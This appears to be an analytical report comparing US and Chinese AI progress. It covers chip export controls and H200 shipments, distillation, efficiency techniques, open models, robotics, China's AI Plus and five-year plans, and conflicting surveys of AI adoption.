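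Much the same happened with the H200, a stronger chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS dropped its presumption of denial, under which it normally refused licences, and began to judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China couldn't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for export. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off-limits.

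The rule could have made a large difference. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that it allowed up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. On Epoch's higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H200s would have slightly more computing power than one year's production, since the H200 is about as fast as the H100.

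Few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States cleared for sale to China arrived. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they reportedly held back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China approved its first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs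 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each (Reuters, carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. China's shortage is therefore partly its own government's choice, and Chinese companies, which wanted the chips, might well have chosen differently. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and build up demand for Chinese chips, and it appears willing to accept slower progress in models to do so.

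Nvidia then stopped these sales. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and gave no reason for the halt on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

A BIS rule issued the day before may matter more. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres, which they could generally do legally. None of the national shares above counts this computing power as China's. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes research that found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. These traces don't show whether the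 chips were smuggled or rented, but they suggest that the best Chinese models still depend on American hardware.

### Money

Chinese developers also earn much less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap is larger among chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in a single quarter.

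Revenue matters because it pays for more chips. Total spending on AI is also far higher in the United States. For now, though, more money would help Chinese developers only up to a point, because they can't legally import Nvidia's best chips at any price. American companies face a milder version of the same problem. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast they can expand, because new factories take years to build.

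### Electricity

China has a large advantage over the United States in electricity, but few chips to use it on. It generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, against about 4,500 in the United States, and in 2025 it added ten times as much generating capacity as the United States did. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Horinger data centre needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts. China added about 300 times that much capacity in 2025. Much of it is solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time, but even at a fifth of its maximum output the new capacity could supply Huawei's chips about 60 times over.

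Cheap and plentiful electricity does help China in one way, because its developers can tolerate chips that use more power for the same calculation, provided they can get the chips.

Problems with electricity supply already delay data-centre projects in the United States. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* says that large transformers can take up to five years to arrive and that about 40% of planned data-centre capacity faces delays over equipment or power. The coalition lobbies to protect American manufacturers, so it has an interest in stressing such shortages. Its figures are compatible with CNAS's conclusion about chips, because a particular site may wait for a transformer even though the industry couldn't get enough chips to fill every site it has planned.

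Power would start to matter to the race if chips became plentiful. American companies would then have more processors than they could power, and the country that could build power stations and grid connections faster would gain. China is a long way from having that many chips. To use even 10 gigawatts at Horinger's rate, it would need nearly five million H100-equivalents, more than five times Huawei's output in 2026. The United States could run short of power sooner, because it receives far more chips and adds far less generating capacity, although its companies can also build data centres abroad.

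### People

Most leading Chinese researchers who have settled in the United States stay there. Of 100 top Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, a loss of about 2% a year. Even a few returnees can matter, however, because someone who has helped train a frontier model knows things that aren't in published papers.

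The Carnegie study covers people who had already moved, so it can't show how many younger researchers now stay in China from the start. Other evidence suggests the number is growing. TIME cites an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more top researchers than the United States. Many of them work in America, but the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. A Stanford analysis, also cited by TIME, found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work. A new $100,000 US fee for skilled-worker visas may keep more Chinese researchers at home.

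Conference papers are a rough measure of talent, and good researchers are less useful where they lack the computing power to test ideas on large models. But Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier with staff mostly educated in China. A shortage of talent doesn't seem to be holding them back, and over a decade talent may become a Chinese advantage.

### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

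The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold difference equals a little over two years of growth. The measured lag of Chinese models is closer to four to nine months, though it might be about two years if a model's ability depended only on how much computing power its country had.

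Part of the explanation is that national totals of computing power are a poor guide to how much goes into any one model. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and several of them train competing frontier models. A Chinese developer can put a larger share of its computing power into one model and rent more abroad. It can also save computing power by learning from a model someone else has already trained.

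Distillation works roughly as follows. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects its answers. It throws out those that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to minimise

L = −Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a question, y is the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student assigns to that answer. The sum runs over all the answers the developer kept. Minimising L makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher did. This is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the search. Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error, and most of the attempts on a hard problem may fail. The student sees only the successful ones.

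OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Three American security agencies made similar accusations in September. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation. A developer still needs a capable model of its own before distillation is much use.

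A developer that relies on distillation can't begin until a better model is available to copy, so it will always be some months behind. It can go further by doing its own trial-and-error training afterwards, and may overtake the model it copied on particular tasks, but this uses the computing power it was trying to save. When American models improve faster, Chinese developers have better models to copy, which may be one reason the lag in months hasn't grown as American progress has sped up. American companies could limit this copying by keeping their best models private for longer, but they would lose the revenue from releasing them sooner.

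Companies can make AI more efficient without a teacher model. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives two examples of how Chinese companies have adapted to scarcity. They process many users' requests together, so that a chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for all of them. They also use different chips to process the question and generate the answer. Huawei designed its two versions of the Ascend 950 around this division, with slower memory in the chip that processes the question. Companies can use the chips they save for research and training.

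These gains are more durable than those from distillation, because no American company can cut them off. But they are also easy to share, and Chinese developers publish much of their work. If a new method doubles what every chip can do and both countries adopt it, the United States still has seven times as much computing power. Chinese developers gain on American ones only if they find such methods first and more often, or if American companies with plenty of chips don't use them.

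## The case that China is running a different race

A shortage of chips matters less to a country that isn't trying to build the most capable model, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China isn't trying to. Chan (2026) told a House committee on 16 April that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". But he thinks Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, and he expects the long-run winner to be the country that gets the most economic and social benefit out of AI.

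Some of Beijing's harshest critics make the same argument as a warning. *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a Daily Caller article republished by the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says Beijing wants to spread its technology so cheaply that the rest of the world builds on it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, though surveys of AI use disagree on which country leads.

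### The missile-gap comparison

An October 2026 article in Foreign Policy, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval summarised in Russian, argues that Washington may be misjudging the race because it tracks the quality of models, while Beijing judges its progress by how widely people use AI at home and abroad. The article suggests this may be a more basic mistake than one the US Air Force made in the late 1950s. Based on the capacity of Soviet factories, the Air Force wrongly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy.

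The comparison is loose, because American officials in the 1950s counted the right thing but got the number wrong. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) uses the same episode to argue that people who expect China to win if American companies slow down misread Beijing's capabilities. That is closer to the history, in which Americans feared a rival that was actually behind. The two arguments could still both be right, since Washington may overrate Chinese models and also pay too little attention to what Chinese companies do with them.

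### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have put much of their effort into making models cheaper to run. In the usual design, a language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's sparse attention first uses a lightweight scoring step to pick the earlier tokens most likely to matter, then makes the full comparison only with those. If it keeps 2,000 of 100,000 tokens, the full comparison for the next token takes one-fiftieth of the computation. The total saving is smaller because the scoring step still covers the whole text.

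In his Brookings article, Chan writes that DeepSeek's V3.2, which uses this method, nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks for AI agents. That looks generous, since the US government's testers later found that V3.2's successor, V4 Pro, was only about as capable as GPT-5.

Companies can also save memory by storing each of a model's parameters less precisely, which is called quantization. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 500 gigabytes at four, which cuts the minimum number of H100 chips needed to hold it from 25 to seven. This helps companies that can't get enough advanced memory. Rounding the parameters after training can make a model less accurate, so Moonshot used the four-bit format while training Kimi K2 Thinking, and the model learned to work with the rounded values.

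American companies also use these techniques and are moving to their own four-bit formats. But Chan sees efficiency as much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

### Free models and paid services

A company that gives its model away hopes to earn money from what people build with it. Developers download the model, adapt it and get used to it, and some later pay for hosting, integration or support. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* gives several examples. Alibaba opened its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Zhipu earns more than 60% of its revenue from installing and supporting AI for businesses. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its popular Doubao chatbot closed.

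The best-known foreign user is Airbnb. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". But Alibaba may earn nothing when a company runs Qwen on its own servers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* connects this with the low revenue of Chinese developers. Openness therefore also depends on efficiency. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) points out that a developer who can't charge much for a model has to keep its training costs down.

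Chinese models are clearly popular with developers:

- They accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to allAfrica's *AI Governance Must Rise Above Cold War Thinking*.
- About 70% of the modified models on that site now start from a Chinese one, by the estimate in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.
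- On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, four of the six most-used models were Chinese in April 2026, as Graylin notes, and seven of the nine most popular in mid-September, according to Minval.

These figures overstate China's share of all AI use. Downloads are free, and a downloaded model may never be used. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and it doesn't record what large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The counts aren't very consistent either. The Cipher Brief reported more than 180,000 models derived from Qwen in April, while allAfrica reported 151,000 in October.

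The Chinese government uses open models in its diplomacy. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and in September he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. An allAfrica opinion piece sympathetic to Beijing argues that access can matter as much to poorer countries as technical sophistication. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) likewise describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. If so, developers who chose a Chinese model for its price could switch to a cheaper one, and open models are easier to replace than most software because no supplier controls access to them.

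A developer also can't take back an open model. Minval reports that Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August because of its cyber capabilities. After the release, developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days one of them posted a version without its safeguards. A month earlier, DT Next's *Risk and reward* had taken the plan to release Kimi K3 openly as a sign that China sincerely regards AI as a technology to share, and that its leaders may not worry much about the dangers. Zhipu's delay suggests that at least one developer does worry about them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to reconsider open releases.

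### Robots, cars and phones

China's strongest claim to a separate lead is in robotics. Chinese robot makers share suppliers with makers of electric cars, phones, batteries and sensors, so they can buy most of what they need nearby and cheaply. Minval cites an estimate by the German research institute MERICS that China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world's total. Unitree alone made more than 5,000 that year. Xiaomi and Nio are testing humanoid robots on car assembly lines, and local governments have helped set up centres where people manually operate robots to produce training data.

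ByteDance and ZTE have released a phone on which the Doubao assistant can operate apps as a person would, such as to order food. Phones of this kind have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat, so their usefulness depends on whether competitors let the assistant use their apps.

Chinese factories had about two million industrial robots in operation in 2024, five times as many as American factories. Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement, so the figure measures automation more than AI. Chan himself thinks American companies are still ahead in AI software for machines, with Waymo and Tesla leading in self-driving cars and Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence among the best in robotics. But he doubts they can match China in mass-producing the hardware.

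*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes how using AI in factories might give China a growing advantage. The factories generate production data, companies use the data to improve their models, and the better models give more factories a reason to use them. American chip controls do little to stop this, because the models can be small and the data comes from the factory floor.

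The known gains are still modest. Minval cites a congressional commission's example of a company in Guangdong that trained a model on camera images to improve quality control, which saves its factory more than $140,000 a year. If 10,000 factories each saved that much, the total would be $1.4 billion, or less than 0.01% of Chinese GDP. A factory may have many such uses, but companies would have to pool their data for the loop to work across whole industries, and Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive to do so.

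### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council (2025), China's central government, addressed AI Plus to all provincial governments and ministries. It wants them to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It mostly encourages companies rather than ordering them, and asks capable companies to make AI part of their strategy and operations. Officials are to help with funding, public procurement and sites where companies can test applications. The State Council also encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

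The plan's best-known targets are a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". The State Council doesn't define this rate, which could be a share of people, companies or devices. The eligible devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables.

Chinese state media don't agree on what the 70% target means either. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) presents it as 70% adoption of smart terminals. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025), in Science and Technology Daily, presents it as 70% adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. If people replace their phones every three years and every new phone counts as a smart terminal, China would pass 70% in a little over two years, even if no factory changed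 how it works. Getting 70% of companies to use AI agents in their daily business would be far harder.

Ministries have set more concrete goals for manufacturing. Their *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, call for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models, specialised models for every industrial sector and 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". These numbers are easier to check, but officials choose the benchmark enterprises, so they can meet that goal by naming them.

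In AI Plus, the State Council asks for deployment, but also for better basic models, new model architectures, domestic AI chips and very large computing clusters, all of which a country would need to compete at the frontier.

### The five-year plan for 2026–2030

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for the whole government. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, the plan gives priority to broad practical use of AI rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other advanced technologies.

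The state takes on much of the work itself. Osaji describes a plan for central control over where companies build data centres. *China Focusing on AI, Robotics, and Space in Its New Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, reports that in the draft, large state-owned companies were to bring AI into industry. Janes notes that the armed forces are to move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous systems. Military use doesn't fit neatly into Chan's three categories, though he acknowledges it elsewhere in his testimony.

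This is also the first important national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The mention could reflect anything from an interest in research to a national goal. The aim of global leadership is equally open to interpretation, because a country could claim to lead based on its models, its robots or the number of people who use its AI.

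### Choice or necessity

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China focuses on deployment because it recognizes its own constraints, which are largely the result of American export controls. Chan thinks that constraints and government policy both played a part. If companies adopted this strategy mainly because they lacked chips, they may abandon it once the shortage ends.

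Chinese companies most likely work on efficiency because they have to. They wanted Nvidia's H200 and rented better chips abroad, so they would presumably train larger models if they could. They also have less to spend. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Releasing models openly is a natural strategy for companies that are behind. A company with the second-best model can't charge much for it, so it gives up little by releasing it, and the release may reduce the leader's profits. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have strong businesses to protect, have both kept some of their leading products closed. If a Chinese company took the overall lead and still released its model, that would be good evidence that openness was more than a tactic.

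China's interest in practical applications, by contrast, predates the 2022 chip controls. Its government launched Internet Plus, the model for AI Plus, in 2015, and its 2017 AI plan already covered industry and public services. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the interest further back, to Deng Xiaoping's decision after 1978 to make science and technology the engine of economic development. China would probably be putting AI into factories and cars even if it could buy every chip it wanted. The idea of a different race therefore fits Chinese industrial policy better than it fits the companies that build the leading models.

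### Weaknesses on both sides

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries have different strategies but argues that the contrast hides weaknesses in both. China tends to subsidise whole industries, and local governments provide most of the support. The resulting competition lowers prices and profits. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Cheap products help technology spread, but low profits leave companies with less money for research. Investors also can't tell how long support will last, since a third of supported industries receive it for only one year.

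China's low use of cloud computing is another obstacle. A company that rents its software through the cloud can receive a new AI tool as an update, while one that runs its own servers may have to install it separately.

The American weakness is that the country depends on a single path. Its enormous investment in chips and data centres pays off only if better models keep producing large gains, and if investors lose confidence, the money could leave quickly. CSIS also stresses how much the two countries use each other's strengths. An American company that builds a service on Qwen, a Chinese model, adds to American adoption, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American exchanges.

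Asia Times raises a risk specific to China's approach. Clever engineering can bring a follower close to the frontier, but it may not produce the next major advance, and China could become permanently second best. That would do China little harm if new methods continued to spread within months, but a great deal of harm if American companies kept them secret.

### Does China's leadership want AGI?

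Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He makes exceptions for some companies, naming DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as people who do talk about AGI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu also talk about it. These four companies make most of the leading Chinese models, so they are hard to treat as exceptions among frontier developers, though they may be exceptions in an industry that includes thousands of companies making applications.

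The evidence about the government is weaker. American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. But this is close to the goal China published in 2017, and a country can want to lead in AI without organising its policy around AGI. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. If she is right, Chan's description of a government that sees AI mainly as a practical tool somewhat understates the importance Beijing gives AI.

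How Beijing allocates chips is probably better evidence of its aims than what it says. A government determined to reach AGI first would want its best laboratories to have the most powerful chips available, yet Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved. This doesn't rule out a long-term ambition, because Beijing may be accepting a delay now so that it can use its own chips for a later attempt. A secret programme is possible, but it would need very large numbers of the same scarce chips.

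Beijing could change course quickly. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the reversal of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, which War on the Rocks describes as the first time they had used a foreign-investment security review to undo a completed acquisition. A government with that much power over private companies could also direct chips, money and researchers to one or two laboratories. That would be much stronger evidence of a race to AGI than a mention of AGI in a five-year plan.

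## Which country uses AI more

Supporters of the deployment framing often assume that China uses AI more widely than the United States. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made a detailed historical case that widespread use matters, but he thinks China is badly placed to benefit from it.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that spreading general-purpose technologies matters more in the US–China rivalry than inventing them. Firms in almost every industry can use these technologies, which include electricity and computers, and their full effect takes decades. Ding contrasts his view with 2018 remarks in which Xi Jinping credited major technical advances with remaking the world.

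A country that invents something can charge a high price for it until rivals copy it, but this mostly enriches one industry. A general-purpose technology can raise productivity across the whole economy, though only after thousands of firms have changed their equipment, working methods and training to suit it. That takes long enough for another country to overtake the inventor. In Ding's theory, the country most likely to overtake it is one with many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular firms' needs.

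He draws mainly on three historical cases:

- In the First Industrial Revolution, from 1760 to 1840, Britain became the leading economy. Ding told The Wire China that the key technology was cheap iron, which made early mechanisation possible.
- In the late 19th century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools more widely through its factories and became the largest industrial power.
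- In the late 20th century, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It never did, which Ding attributes largely to the wider spread of computing through the American economy.

Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, the United States also had a larger home market than Germany or Japan. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding also discusses the Soviet Union and argues that decentralisation helped America win the Cold War. Independent firms can try several versions of a technology, while a central planner may commit the whole country to the wrong one.

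Ding (2023) finds that China is better at innovating than at diffusing technology. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding told a Senate committee that a country's capacity to diffuse technology differs from its capacity to innovate, and that judged by diffusion, China "is far from being a science and technology superpower". People who look only at a country's best laboratories and companies can miss this because they learn little about the average firm.

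Some of Ding's evidence is now old. He called China "still very much a fast follower" in AI in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a month before DeepSeek released R1. R1 showed how good a Chinese laboratory was, but it did not resolve Ding's main doubt, which is about what happens after a laboratory succeeds.

AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies. Microsoft calls it the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history, according to CSIS. But a person can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a firm may need years to reorganise its work around AI. Ding's theory is about that reorganisation, so rapid growth in the number of users doesn't refute it.

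### The case for an American lead

A *Foreign Affairs* article of November 2026 uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States has the decisive advantage in adoption. According to Minval's Russian version, the article begins with two waves of enthusiasm that faded. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, the international press reported that Chinese state companies, hospitals and local governments were rapidly adopting its models. Some months later, analysts found that this use was limited and superficial. Many institutions had bought self-contained machines with the model installed but had not connected it to their everyday software. In January 2026, foreign observers took the excitement over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as another sign of Chinese superiority, but security flaws and weak performance limited its spread.

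These two disappointments are a good reason to distrust early reports of adoption, which can lead people to make the error Qian describes, mistaking "examples as the whole landscape". But the disappointments don't show that American institutions did any better with comparable tools.

The article's main argument is that American firms already have the digital systems that AI needs. They use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese firms, and the American market for enterprise software, such as programs for tracking customers, is about ten times as large. This software stores a firm's records in a form that an AI assistant can read, while a firm that keeps its records in separate spreadsheets has to organise them first.

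Hospitals are the clearest example. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek found they had no information systems that could collect and process the data it needed. Many hospitals and clinics, especially in the countryside, still record patients' details on paper, and electronic records are often incomplete or follow different standards. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals can use AI to suggest treatments, predict health risks and simplify billing.

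The article also says that American universities work more closely with companies than Chinese ones do. This matters because companies often know which problems need solving and university researchers know the newest methods. Weak protection of intellectual property makes Chinese universities wary of such partnerships. The United States has encouraged them since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which gave universities incentives and patent rights to commercialise their research. China's state news agency lists poor exchange between industry and universities among the five main weaknesses of Chinese AI. This is stronger evidence than an American critic's opinion, because the agency has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

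Several of the article's figures are old, and some have no date.

| Indicator | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of cloud services | More than twice the Chinese rate | – | None given |
| Enterprise software market | About ten times the Chinese market | – | None given |
| Rank among 76 countries for access to and use of cloud services | 17th | Lower half | 2022 |
| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies | More than twice as many as China | – | 2015–2019 |
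| Doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | About 34,000 | About 50,000 | 2022 |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 150 | 38 | 2023–2024 |

The figures on joint papers were already several years old when ChatGPT appeared. Relations between universities and companies change slowly, so those figures may still be roughly right. Cloud use can change faster, so the 2022 ranking is a weak guide to 2026. Good cloud services also aren't enough to lead in cloud use, since 16 countries ranked above the United States.

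The software comparison probably exaggerates the American lead as well. If it measures spending, it undercounts use by Chinese firms that pay less for software or write their own, though they may use it just as heavily.

The count of universities fits Ding's theory well. China trains more doctoral graduates than the United States, but its AI expertise is spread across about a quarter as many universities. A manufacturer in a smaller Chinese city may have trouble finding a nearby university that can help it. However, a university needs only one published researcher to be counted, which is a low threshold and doesn't measure how many engineers it trains.

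The article is least convincing on central planning. It warns that local officials who follow AI Plus too closely might move money from health care, where AI has already proved useful, to the plan's vaguer goal of global cooperation. That is possible, but the article gives no example. Its related point about state-owned companies is more plausible. If Beijing picks a national champion and protects it from competition, other firms may not want its products.

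All these indicators describe conditions for adoption that a country can sometimes do without. China became a pioneer of cashless payments despite being less digitised overall than the United States. A Chinese shop can use a chatbot to write product descriptions without having bought enterprise software, but a hospital that wants to predict which patients will fall ill needs their records. The American advantage should therefore be largest where AI depends on a firm's own data.

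### The case for a Chinese lead

Many observers think China is well ahead in using AI. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, told a conference in October 2026 that China was far ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. He pointed to Beijing's ambitious programmes, but as Qian warns, a stated ambition doesn't prove that firms are using AI.

Terrell (2026), in *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems*, makes the stronger argument that Chinese organisations are more willing to change how they work. Ding also thinks that a technology brings benefits only after such changes, so the two disagree about which country is making them. Terrell cites more than 600 million registered users of generative AI in China by 2024, and hundreds of models in use in settings from hospitals to logistics systems. But registrations can count one person several times,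 and they include people who tried a service only once. The hospitals may also be the same kind of example that *Foreign Affairs* found disappointing on closer inspection.

Active users are a better measure. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, equal to roughly a third of China's 1.1 billion internet users. ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, but its users are spread around the world, so the comparison doesn't show which country uses AI more.

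Token counts have a similar problem. OpenRouter's usage ranking leaves out most of the world's AI traffic and doesn't show which countries the users are in. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 topped that ranking in May 2026, and *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) called it the most widely used AI in the world.

Token counts also give a lot of weight to a few kinds of work. An agent that spends an hour repairing software may use as many tokens as thousands of people who each ask a short question. So even a reliable national total would be a better measure of how much text models process than of how many people or firms benefit.

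China has a clearer lead in factory robots, although these measure automation more than AI. In 2024 it had five times as many as the United States, but the gap is much smaller relative to population. By CSIS's figures, China had about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people and the United States about 1.8, a lead of roughly 16%.

Rhodium Group finds a similar division between hardware and software. It rates China as dominant in connected devices, and an American-led group of advanced economies as dominant in cloud infrastructure and digital applications. These ratings compare the strength of suppliers, which may sell much of their output abroad, so they don't directly measure use within each country. They still suggest that AI will reach Chinese users more often through machines and American users more often through office software.

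In a Stanford University survey cited in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, 84% of Chinese respondents said they were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Workers who expect AI to help them have less reason to resist it. But if optimism had a large effect on adoption, China should be well ahead in surveys of AI use at work, and the survey results conflict on whether it is.

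### What surveys of use have found

| Survey or estimate | What it counts | Population | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, in CSIS | Organisations "using GenAI" | Surveyed organisations | July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, in CSIS | AI use | Respondents in Greater China and North America | March 2025 | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, in CSIS | People who use AI | Working-age population | November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
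| US Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | American firms | November 2025 | – | 18% |
| US Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | American firms | July 2026 | – | 22% |
| Terrell | Registered users of generative AI | China | 2024 | More than 600 million | – |
| 80,000 Hours | Monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot | Users of one service | Late 2026 | About 380 million | – |

China is ahead in the first survey, the two countries are level in the second, and the United States is ahead in the third. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so comparing them by date doesn't show whether the United States has overtaken China.

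A mid-2024 survey by SAS, an American software company, found that Chinese organisations were 18 percentage points more likely than American ones to use generative AI, but slightly less likely to have fully implemented it. Chinese organisations may therefore have been quicker to try AI but no further along in making it part of their work, much as *Foreign Affairs* describes with DeepSeek. The survey was done before R1 made DeepSeek widely known.

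McKinsey's overall figures are almost identical, but the pattern of use differs. In Greater China, 25% of respondents regularly used AI for work and 31% used it for both work and personal purposes. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%. Each pair adds up to its region's overall figure, which suggests that the same proportion of people used AI at work and that North Americans were more likely to use it privately too. Both overall figures had risen from below 20% in an earlier survey.

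Microsoft's estimate gives the United States the clearest lead, but only in the share of the population that uses AI. CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages correspond to about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. A company that wants customers or data may care more about the total number of users. The share matters more for productivity, and growth forecasts generally depend on how much of an economy's work AI affects.

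Microsoft's estimate for China may be too low. It is probably less reliable than the one for the United States, because most Chinese people use services from Chinese companies, whose records Microsoft doesn't have. China would have needed about 257 million users to match the American rate, around 107 million more than Microsoft estimated. A year later, ByteDance's chatbot alone had 380 million monthly users. Some of the difference between that number and Microsoft's estimate must be growth, and monthly accounts aren't the same as people, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about which country was ahead even in November 2025.

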